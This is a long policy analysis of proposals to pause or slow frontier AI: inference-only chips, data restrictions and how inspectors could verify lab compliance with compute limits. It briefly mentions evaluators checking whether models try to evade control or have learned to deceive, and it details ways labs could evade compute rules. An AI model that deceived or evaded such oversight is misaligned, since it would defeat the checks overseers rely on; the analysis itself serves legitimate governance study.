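In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on what they call a "hardwired pause". They propose that governments stop the production of chips capable of training frontier models and allow factories to make inference-only chips instead. As the new chips became plentiful, governments would phase out the old ones. Meanwhile, inspectors would register existing chips and check that nobody was using them for forbidden training.

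The plan relies on operations that training needs but inference doesn't. To train a model, chips must work backwards from each error, calculate how to adjust the model's settings and store the new values. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, one of the authors, explains that an inference-only chip would restrict these operations. Even many of these chips would be of no practical use for training a new frontier model.

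Manufacturers could go further and build an approved model's settings permanently into the circuits. According to Mint, such chips already exist but aren't very attractive to buyers, because developers replace frontier models quickly. During a pause, the approved models would stay current for much longer.

If an inference-only chip could run any model, a lab might still do reinforcement learning by using thousands of these chips to run the model's attempts at a task and a few old chips to adjust the model. A chip that ran only approved models would prevent this, since it couldn't run the adjusted version.

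Stopping the production of AI chips would probably be the easiest part to enforce. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on AI video, cites estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production, which also supplies chips for phones and other devices. A limit on memory and on packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, would therefore fall mostly on AI. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that governments could stop AI chip production and still allow other chips to be made under supervision.

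The authors estimate that the pause could last "a decade or more", depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient. Holliday gives a figure of about ten years and says the full period assumes that both the United States and China take part.

Ten years seems optimistic if algorithms keep improving at their recent pace. The statistician William Fithian, a coauthor of the article, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds every year for ten years, two of those chips could train an equally capable model in the same time. A model that would need 100 times as much compute today would then take about 170. Fithian and his coauthors acknowledge that it may be impossible to detect someone who evades the limits by training a small model on a single computer.

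If efficiency improved only 1.5-fold a year, repeating Astra's training after ten years would still take about 1,700 chips, and the plan looks much more realistic. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth over ten years. Efficiency gains might slow because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but Barnett's results suggest that the slowdown from this alone could be modest. Removing almost all of the old chips would also help, because even efficient training methods need chips.

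The proposal would also require governments to count existing chips thoroughly and monitor factories strictly. They would have to regulate the developers of approved models, who would otherwise become privileged monopolists. Scientists could continue to use training-capable chips for declared research at internationally governed sites.

### The Texas pause on data centres

A recent order in Texas shows how slowly a limit on data centres can affect research. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre project seeking to connect to the state's main electricity grid. He wanted to protect the grid, water supplies and local communities, not to slow AI. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that the grid operator, ERCOT, was considering requests for more than 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. The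 grid's record demand was 91 gigawatts.

ERCOT immediately paused a planning study of large new power users, known as Batch Zero, and stopped giving data centres that would draw 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. Seventy-five megawatts could run up to 60,000 H100s, not counting the power for cooling and networking. A separate pause on state environmental permits for data centres ran from September to mid-November. As of 28 November, National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* had found no public sign that ERCOT's pause had ended. ERCOT's reports on the audit are due on 10 December.

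The governor's order applied to projects seeking a connection, so data centres that already had one could keep operating. They include the Stargate site in Texas, where OpenAI trained Astra, according to Holliday. A lab with chips there could start another training run the day after the order, and the shortage of new sites probably made its existing capacity more valuable.

The order could affect research quickly only where a data centre was nearly ready and waiting for permission to switch on. Most projects in the planning study were at an earlier stage, so a few months' delay in 2026 may not reduce the number of working chips until years later. Many of these projects might never have opened anyway. In June the chair of the state's utility commission said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". In September ERCOT provisionally placed 204 projects, totalling 66.4 gigawatts,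 in the study's top tier and excluded 373 projects, totalling 302.2 gigawatts.

Developers also had ways around the pause. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) noted that the order might not cover about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or data centres that generate all their power on site. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised developers in a hurry to consider options that avoid ERCOT's approval process. Developers could also build in another state.

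Even a complete halt to new chips would take time to have much effect. Suppose a lab's compute had been doubling every six months and then stopped growing. After four months, about as long as the Texas pause has lasted, the lab would have 63% of the chips it had planned. If research pace follows the square root of compute, as in Gan's main scenario, the lab would be working at 79% of its planned pace after four months and 50% after a year. But it would still have as many chips as when the halt began, and better models could make its research faster than it was at that point.

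The imaginary lab could also move the 35,000 chips that serve customers to training and experiments. This would raise its research compute from 55,000 chips to 90,000 and make up for more than four months of lost growth. A regulator could prevent this by combining the halt with a minimum share of chips for customers. Without such a rule, the shortage might affect customers well before it affected researchers.

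## Restricting access to shared data

A regulator could also try to slow AI developers by restricting shared data. No prominent proposal makes this the main way to pause AI. The AI Futures Project's list of eight things a pacing rule could act on includes compute, model capabilities and researchers, but not training data. Data restrictions are more useful for supporting other measures. They can close a loophole in compute limits and keep some dangerous knowledge out of models.

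### Who controls shared data

"Shared data" can mean three quite different things.

| | Examples | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets and research platforms | Web archives, protein structures, government scientific records | The host, or the agency that funds it |
| Data that companies sell or pool | Licensed news archives, forum posts, tasks written by paid experts | The seller, or the members of the pool under their contract |
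| Records and outputs of deployed models | Customers' conversations, answers written by a model | The company that runs the model and, for their own conversations, its customers |

Companies already use this power against each other. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models, accusing OpenAI of breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said OpenAI could still use Claude for safety tests and comparisons with its own models. OpenAI had presumably already trained its next major model, GPT-5, which it released shortly afterwards.

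### Why data is harder to withhold than chips

Sastry and colleagues rate data as only moderately excludable, below compute but above algorithms, because published data are easy to copy. They note that societies mostly rely on intellectual property rights, contracts and criminal law to prevent copying, but these work imperfectly, especially across borders. They also worry that such rules will mainly hold back the developers who obey them.

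GISAID, for example, is a database of virus sequences whose users must identify themselves and accept its terms. In 2023, scientists studying the origin of COVID-19 downloaded genetic data on samples from a market in Wuhan before the data disappeared from the site. GISAID temporarily suspended their accounts after they published an analysis, but they already had the data and anyone could read their findings.

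Labs can also find substitutes for much of the data they lose. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within about a year, website owners had told AI companies' crawlers not to collect about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web text, and more than 28% of the text from its most important sources. Frontier models kept improving quickly, although nobody knows how much better they would have been without these restrictions. Crawlers can ignore the instructions, and older copies of the pages remain in circulation.

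An operator has more control if the data never leave its computers. In the European project MELLODDY, ten drug companies trained models together from 2019 to 2022. Each kept its chemical records private and shared only adjustments to the common part of the model. A company that left such a project would take its data with it, but the others would keep whatever the model had already learned.

### How much a model loses when it loses data

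The best-known formula for the value of extra training data comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting text. N is the number of adjustable settings in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. E is the error that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the other constants from experiments, with β at about 0.28.

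If a lab loses 10% of its training data, D falls to 0.9D, and the last term grows by a factor of

1 ÷ 0.9^0.28 = 1.03

The data term therefore rises by about 3%, and the total error rises by much less. Chinchilla, the main model in the paper, had 70 billion settings and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Its data term is about 0.16 out of a total error of 1.94. The table shows what Chinchilla would have lost with less data. The last column assumes that its developers trained a larger model on the remaining text to compensate.

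| Data lost | Rise in data term | Rise in total error | Compute needed to make up for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0.3% | 7% more |
| 50% | 21% | 1.8% | About 2.5 times as much |
| 90% | 91% | 7.6% | No amount is enough |

No amount is enough in the last row because the data term grows by more than the entire model-size term, so even an infinitely large model would do worse than the original. A restriction on general training data would have to be nearly total to have this effect, and shutting a single research platform would remove far too little data.

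Later work mostly suggests that data restrictions would be less effective. Besiroglu and colleagues re-analysed the original experiments in 2024 and estimated β at about 0.37, which would slightly increase the effect of the 10% loss, raising the data term by 4%. But in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times was nearly as good as having new text. A lab that lost half its data could train on the rest twice and do nearly as well, provided it hadn't already been repeating its data.

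The formula also treats all text as equally useful. If the missing 10% contains nearly all of a lab's material on one subject, such as the behaviour of materials in a fusion reactor, the model may become much worse at that subject while its average error hardly changes.

Synthetic data, which AI models generate, is another substitute. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported that models deteriorated when each generation was trained on the previous one's output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that developers could avoid this by adding synthetic text to the original data instead of replacing it. Microsoft used synthetic data for about 40% of the training mix for its small model phi-4. The model outperformed GPT-4o, which had generated much of that data, on some science and mathematics tests.

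Hoffmann's formula doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which requires tasks and a way to score the results more than it requires text. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the relationship between compute and performance, in which gains eventually level off. To slow reinforcement learning by restricting data, a regulator would have to restrict the supply of tasks, but labs can write these themselves or have models write them.

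### Ordering a company to delete data or models

A lab that is refused new access still has the data it has already downloaded. An order to delete that data goes further, and an order to delete the models trained on it can set the lab back by a whole training run.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has issued several such orders. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the first came in 2019, when the FTC told the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms that came even partly from illegally collected Facebook data. The FTC later alleged that Everalbum, which developed a photo storage app, had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. Under a settlement that became final in 2021, Everalbum had to delete those people's photos and videos, along with any models and algorithms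 it had developed using its users' uploads. According to Mintz, the company had 90 days to destroy the models, and the order covered those developed "in whole or in part" with the data.

That wording would be severe for a frontier lab. If the imaginary lab had used a platform's records for just 1% of its training data, it would have to delete the finished model and repeat a training run that takes 100 days and costs $192 million. If it had also trained other models on the deleted model's answers, it might have to delete those too. A frontier lab could not recover as easily as a legal commentary on LexBlog suggested. The commentary argued that large companies could absorb such a loss and rebuild their models in days or weeks, which may have been true of the facial-recognition models of the time.

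But deletion often comes too late to slow AI development. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, without telling the users. The FTC began investigating in 2019 and announced a settlement with OkCupid and its parent company, Match Group, in March 2026. Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, then certified that it had deleted the photos, and it told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. By then, Clarifai had had the photos for about 12 years. Nobody outside the company knows whether anything derived from those models survives elsewhere.

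No regulator appears to have made a frontier lab delete a major model. The closest case may be Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, but the settlement didn't require it to delete any model.

These remedies also depend on how a company got its data, but a developer can build a dangerous model from lawfully obtained data. The law paper *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* reports that regulators and litigants have since sought algorithmic disgorgement, the destruction of models tainted by illegality, in a wider range of cases. Using it to pause AI would still require a new law that made the training itself illegal, and such a law could simply forbid the training.

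### The Genesis Mission platform

The largest new shared data system in the United States belongs to the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. His executive order, published in the Federal Register, calls for a platform that gives secure access to proprietary, government and open scientific datasets, and to synthetic data generated on the Department of Energy's computers. More than 15 federal agencies are to contribute research funding, facilities and specialised datasets, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

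The department demonstrated the platform in July 2026. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that the platform offers datasets from the national laboratories, simulation tools and a gateway that lets researchers choose among leading AI models. Research teams from 342 institutions were to receive access.

Frontier labs are closely involved, but mainly as suppliers. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that 11 companies pledged a total of $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium in October, including $200 million from OpenAI. There seems to be no public evidence that any of these labs trains its commercial models on the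 platform's data. If the government excluded the labs, the scientists who use their models through the gateway might lose more than the labs would.

It isn't clear whether the government could suspend a lab under the platform's existing terms. The order directs the department to write standard data-use agreements and uniform access rules for outside collaborators, according to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the order requires "uniform and stringent" processes for data access, with strong vetting of outside users. One part of the platform, the American Science Cloud, connects data, models and computers across the department's laboratories. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* states that access is restricted to approved research teams but doesn't mention suspension.

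The department probably has, or could easily give itself, the power to suspend users. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of ACCESS, a separate US programme that provides scientists with computing time, reserves the right to "regulate, suspend or terminate" a user's access. Suspension would also be technically simple, since Genesis users sign in through a single system. But such clauses are meant for users who break the rules. A lab that had kept to its agreement could reasonably object if the department suspended it just to slow its research.

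### Data rules that support compute limits

The AI Futures Project proposes two restrictions on data to accompany its requirement that labs use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers. Without these restrictions, a lab could still use some of the chips meant for customers to advance its research.

A lab could evade limits on its research computing by having a customer do part of the research. The lab could sell computing to an outside company, which would use the lab's own models to write training examples or attempt reinforcement learning tasks. The company would then sell the best results back to the lab. The chips that did this work would be recorded as serving a customer. To prevent this, labs would have to agree not to buy any AI-generated data from outside.

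The other way is to train on data from real customers. A lab whose models answer millions of questions a day accumulates a record of which answers people accepted, which they corrected and which tasks the models failed. The AI Futures Project would forbid labs to train on customer data or any other data they save while serving customers. This would change current practice, since in 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic trained on conversations from consumer accounts unless the user opted out.

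The loophole could be large. Under the group's floors, the imaginary lab has 70,000 chips for customers, 25,000 for safety research and 5,000 for capability research. Suppose a friendly contractor rents 10,000 of the customer chips to generate reinforcement learning data for the lab. The lab's capability research then actually uses 15,000 chips instead of 5,000. On Gan's main assumptions, including the contribution from safety research, the lab's research pace rises from 45% of the unrestricted pace to 63%, so the lab recovers about a third of the pace lost to the floors while appearing to comply with them.

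Both rules would be hard to define. Many labs pay experts to write problems and model answers, and those experts may well use AI to draft them. A strict rule would ban such data, while a loose one would let contractors present lightly edited AI output as human work. The ban on customer data could also harm safety. Labs need examples of real misuse to train systems to detect it, and the AI Futures Project's wording of the rule makes no exception for this. An exception for monitoring systems seems sensible, as long as the lab can't use the same data to improve the model it sells.

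Neither rule covers data that a lab generates before the restrictions begin, a problem the group raises about its stopgap pause. Lawmakers could also ban training on stockpiled data, but synthetic text doesn't reliably show when a model wrote it, so auditors would need the lab's records.

### Science, safety testing and competition

A broad restriction on shared data would hurt many people who aren't building frontier models. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists have been adding to since 1971. Biologists around the world now use its predictions. If AI developers had lost access to the archive in the late 2010s, biologists would have gone without one of their most useful tools, while general-purpose chatbots would have developed much as they did.

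Safety researchers depend on shared data as well. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of one million real conversations with 25 models, lets outsiders study how people try to misuse chatbots and test ways to stop them. If governments restricted the release of model outputs to prevent rivals from training on them, they would need to let independent testers keep their access, as Anthropic did for OpenAI's safety tests.

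Closing public sources would also favour companies with large private stores, such as Google with YouTube or Meta with its social networks. Suppose a restriction removes 10% of a large company's training data and 50% of a smaller rival's. By Hoffmann's formula, the data term rises by 3% for the large company and 21% for the rival. A limit on the size of training runs would instead constrain the largest companies first.

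### Keeping hazardous data out of models

The case for restricting data is strongest when the data are narrow, dangerous and useful to few people, such as detailed experimental results on how mutations make a virus spread more easily. Most AI developers don't need such data, so restricting access would do little harm. It could also help control specialised biology models, which limits on compute may miss.

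Some evidence suggests that leaving hazardous material out of training works. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out text that could help someone make biological weapons. The filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of that subject without hurting their performance on others. The effect withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, far more than earlier safeguards had survived. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

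Filtering training data doesn't help much when the data remain public. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Black and colleagues (2025) restored some of the missing ability by training the published model further on freely available sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans.

Restricting access would prevent this for data that scientists haven't yet released, but not for data that is already public. The US National Institutes of Health already keeps genetic data from many human studies in a controlled database, where researchers must apply for access and explain what they plan to do. A similar system for the most dangerous pathogen data would slow some legitimate work on vaccines and disease surveillance, because researchers would have to wait for approval. That delay seems acceptable if the restricted category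 stays small, but officials would face pressure to widen it after every alarming result.

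## Checking that a lab complies

The information an inspector needs depends on the rule. A daily penalty only requires knowing whether the forbidden training is still running, while a limit on shares of compute requires a breakdown of everything the lab's chips do.

| Rule | What inspectors must find out | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Daily penalty for continuing to train | Whether large-scale training is going on | Lowest |
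| Ceiling on operations per run | How many operations went into one model | Medium |
| Restriction on data | Where the training data came from | High |
| Limit on shares of compute | How the lab divides its chips among customers, safety research and capability research | Highest |

This ranking is a judgement about how much access to the lab an inspector needs. Tens of thousands of chips training one model leave traces in electricity use, network traffic and cloud bills, so an outsider can often detect them. Counting a run's operations also requires complete records for several months and a rule about which work belongs to the run. Tracing data requires reading the lab's files, and a copied file may not show where it came from. Checking how compute is divided is hardest because even an inspector who has read everything may be unable to tell whether an experiment is safety research.

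### Evidence from outside the lab

A chip register records who owns each AI chip and where it is, and inspectors visit data centres to count the chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a 2025 paper by three MIRI researchers, judged that tracking shipments and inspecting sites faced no technological obstacles. A register shows the maximum computing power a lab has, which is enough to enforce a cap on chips, but it doesn't show what the chips are computing. It also misses smuggled chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that developers can rent data centres in other countries. As of late 2026, no government appears to keep a general register of AI chips.

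Cloud companies, which rent chips to many labs, already keep records for billing. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that these companies could probably use such data to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running inference, and how much compute the job has used. Without access to the customer's code and files, the companies couldn't tell what data the model was trained on or whether the customer had run a particular safety test. Cloud companies could also help with enforcement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers notify a government before a large run, and the cloud company checks the notification before providing the chips.

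Cloud records are weakest as evidence when a lab such as Google owns its data centres, because it would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover companies' internal use too, but someone would still have to check those records. The United States began building a reporting system under a 2023 executive order, which directed officials to require cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Cloud companies still have the records, but no US rule appears to require them to report a domestic lab's training.

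Meters on power lines and network cables could detect training while it happens. During pretraining, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power use can rise and fall with them. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts when it trained Llama 3. Chips that serve customers work in smaller groups that are not synchronized with each other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting meters that could be added to existing equipment and send their readings to inspectors. The meters would not reveal what the chips were calculating, and a lab could make the pattern harder to detect by running unneeded calculations during the pauses.

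Inspectors could also limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips could serve customers but not train a large model together. The MIRI researchers rated data-centre controls, including this one, as technically ready. Operators measure power and network traffic to run their sites, but no government appears to use the readings to check on training.

The most detailed outside evidence would come from attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software it has run. Recent chips support a related feature called confidential computing. With it, a lab and an evaluator can agree on a test program, run it on the lab's secret model and see only the result. The UN board doubts that this is secure against every government.

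A chip that could certify any property of a training run, such as its total operations, is still an idea. Among the experts cited by the UN board, the most optimistic estimate is that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it is impossible. Even if the design worked, manufacturers would need years to replace enough of the world's chips. Some customers use confidential computing to protect their data, but nobody appears to use attestation to enforce a limit on training.

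### Evidence from inside the lab

Employees know things that meters can't record, such as why a manager moved a job to a different budget. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviewing and protecting whistleblowers could be enough to verify how a lab divides its compute, if the government is willing to impose harsh penalties. This would cost little, but a lab can limit how many people know about a violation, and employees who own valuable shares have a reason to keep quiet. An absence of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a lab is complying.

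California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who noticed research running on chips meant for customers might not be protected.

An embedded auditor with enough access can read code, job records and internal messages, and question the people who wrote them, without waiting for a complaint. The MIRI researchers thought in 2025 that this would take significant effort to put into practice. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to admit outside evaluators, though none of the evaluators is there to enforce a limit on compute.

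### What evaluators have been allowed to see

Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving METR this access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (how the models are designed). Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question.

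Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes compute and training information as too commercially sensitive to publish, which is one reason the company shows it to evaluators instead.

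METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR almost certainly needed a lot of information about the company's compute to reach that conclusion, so an auditor with similar access could probably check whether the company was keeping to a compute limit.

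The public can't check METR's reasoning as easily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that the redacted material includes most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. A law could avoid this problem by giving the regulator the full report.

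The terms were still better than those of an earlier review of Anthropic's safety claims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations as its first embedded assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

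| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, its attempts at tasks and monitoring records |
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to evade control | Selected models, training data and staff, for four months |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts, for six weeks |
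| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training by studying models' inner workings | "Deep access" to models and systems, without published details |

These terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access, although Transluce may publish what OpenAI refused. If an employee who hasn't been approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and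 that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The gaps would matter more if the assessors had to enforce a compute limit. An auditor who is allowed to look only at the largest reinforcement learning run can't tell whether the lab has started another one.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier pilot that gave evaluators more non-public information than before. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI took part. Neither Google nor Meta appears to have announced embedded evaluators since September.

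Even with full access, auditors have more material than they can read. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

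Auditors could check a random sample instead. Suppose the imaginary lab runs 10,000 jobs a month and mislabels 1% of them. An auditor who examines 300 jobs has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mislabelled job, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95. If the lab puts all its forbidden work into one huge job, the chance falls to 3%. The auditor should therefore sample chip-hours rather than jobs. If the huge job takes up 1% of the lab's chip-hours, checking 300 randomly chosen chip-hours restores the 95% chance. These chances hold only if the auditor can recognise forbidden work.

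### Telling training from inference

Pretraining is fairly easy to recognise, but reinforcement learning is not, because a model attempting a task runs much as it does when it answers a customer. If the imaginary lab uses 16,000 chips to run the model's attempts and 4,000 to adjust its settings, an inspector who counts only the 4,000 will miss four fifths of the chips used for reinforcement learning.

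Synthetic data causes similar confusion, though the training may come months later. A model that answers a million mathematics questions could be helping schoolchildren or producing training data for its successor, and the chips would behave the same way in both cases. The auditor therefore has to find out where the lab stores the answers and which training programs can read them, which Heim and colleagues' cloud records wouldn't show. The lab might also save the answers for an innocent reason and later decide to train on them.

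An auditor can compare a lab's sales with the number of chips it says are serving customers. If the lab reports 70,000 chips, its sales should be large enough to account for them. This check is imperfect, because free users take up chips without adding to sales, and a friendly contractor that generates training data for the lab would count as a paying customer. The auditor would need to look closely at the largest accounts and any account connected to the lab.

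### Telling safety research from capability research

An auditor with enough access can usually work out whether a job was part of training. Whether a job was safety research is harder to determine, because one experiment can serve both safety and capability. An embedded auditor may come to know the work almost as well as the lab does, but that knowledge won't help them separate the two purposes.

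An auditor could read all of a lab's code and watch how its tools are used without being able to say how much of the compute was for safety. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is an example. A tool that shows what a model is learning might reveal that it has learned to deceive people, but engineers could use the same tool to find out why a training run has stopped improving, and so build a more capable model.

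METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about a classification after looking at much of the same evidence. In its August risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models had not crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low but judged it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had at least defined that threshold by a rate of progress, two years' worth in one year, whereas safety research has no comparable measure.

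Mistakes in classifying research could undo much of a limit. If a fifth of the work counted as safety work at the imaginary lab under the AI Futures Project's floors is really capability research, the lab is using 10,000 chips for capabilities, twice as many as the rule allows.

Besides requiring publication, a regulator could use a fixed rule for projects that mix safety and capability research. It might count half of each mixed project as safety research, but labs would then add a little safety work to every experiment. It might instead count everything as capability research unless it appeared on an approved list, which would discourage new kinds of safety research. Auditors could also check a year later which results the lab had used in its next model, which would be more objective but too late to stop the lab from getting that model.

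### Counting the operations in a run

An auditor can estimate the size of a run from the chips or from the model. The imaginary lab's original run takes 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations if its chips are H100s that average 40% of their full speed. If the lab claimed an average of 20%, it would report 7 × 10²⁵ operations and appear to be under a ceiling of 10²⁶.

To check this claim, the auditor can use the standard approximation that pretraining takes six operations per adjustable setting for each token of text. For a model with one trillion settings that reads 23 trillion tokens, the total is

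6 × 10¹² × 2.3 × 10¹³ = 1.4 × 10²⁶

If the two estimates differ widely, the auditor should ask why. In some newer designs, only part of the model processes each token, so the auditor has to know the design to work out how many settings to count. METR might not be able to make this check at Anthropic, because it can't see the model's design.

A lab can also reduce its total by defining the run narrowly. It might have a contractor do some of the work, call the second half of a long run a new model, or leave out the compute it used to generate data. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier proposed seven principles for closing such loopholes. They wanted standards that were hard to game, were consistent between companies and didn't penalise developers for reducing risks.

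Suppose a rule forbids building a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the lab reports 8 × 10²⁵ for a smaller model. The table below lists the work an auditor finds. All the figures are invented, and the last column applies the three researchers' aims to the example.

| Work | Operations (× 10²⁵) | Should it count towards the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8.0 | Yes |
| Attempts at reinforcement learning tasks | 1.5 | Yes, because their scores shape the model |
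| Adjustments after those attempts | 0.5 | Yes |
| Synthetic text that an older model wrote for this one | 1.0 | Yes, or labs could move work into data generation |
| An abandoned run | 1.2 | No, unless the lab reused its settings |
| Small experiments | 2.0 | No, but they count as capability research under a limit on shares |
| Safety tests of the finished model | 0.6 | No, or the lab would have a reason to test less |

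The work that should count comes to 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, so the model exceeds the limit by 10%. Counting only pretraining and the later adjustments would give 8.5 × 10²⁵, and the model would appear legal.

The older model's training is harder to account for. Aguirre proposes counting all of it when a model is trained on a larger model's outputs. If the older model took 10²⁶ operations to train, the new model's total would then be 2.1 × 10²⁶. This makes sense if most of the new model's abilities came from the older one, but it seems excessive if the older model only rewrote a few web pages. A rule could count the older model's training only when its outputs made up more than a set share of the new model's data, although labs would then aim to stay just below that share.

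### Checking at home and between states

A government can give auditors legal access to labs in its own country and punish labs for false records. A lab that falsified its records would also have to keep many employees quiet. The evidence therefore doesn't have to be impossible to fake, and embedded auditors, cloud records and protected whistleblowers could probably provide enough assurance without new chips.

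Rival states can rely on much less, because a foreign government might help its own labs cheat. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the equipment would have to detect tampering, and that several countries would need to examine it for secret "backdoors". Each side would also have to make sure that nobody altered or smuggled chips before installation. Inspections are also a security risk, because a data centre's location and capacity may reveal military secrets. One possible solution is for rival states to build and guard neutral data centres together.

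The board reports no consensus on whether hardware could give rival states assurance they would accept. While that technology develops, the board suggests starting with self-reporting or audit trails protected by cryptography. Self-reporting would be a weak basis for a pause between rivals.

States can more easily verify rules about things they can observe directly. The MIRI researchers argue that rivals could readily confirm that advanced chip production had stopped, because satellite images and electricity use would show whether a factory had closed. Satellites can't show whether a lab spends 25% of its compute on safety research, so an agreement between rivals would probably have to limit chips, factories or very large training runs, and let each government set its own rules on how labs divide their compute.

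## Legal powers to order a restriction, and safeguards against misuse

As of December 2026, neither the US government nor the European Commission has a clear legal power to stop an ordinary training run or to limit the share of computing power a lab spends on research. Both can act more easily against a finished model. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide in a single evening, though the export law used for the order probably didn't cover the case.

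### What existing laws allow

The AI Futures Project argued that the US government could require pacing today, but this was mainly a claim about practical readiness. The group acknowledges that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress, and that an agency with the power to compel audits may too.

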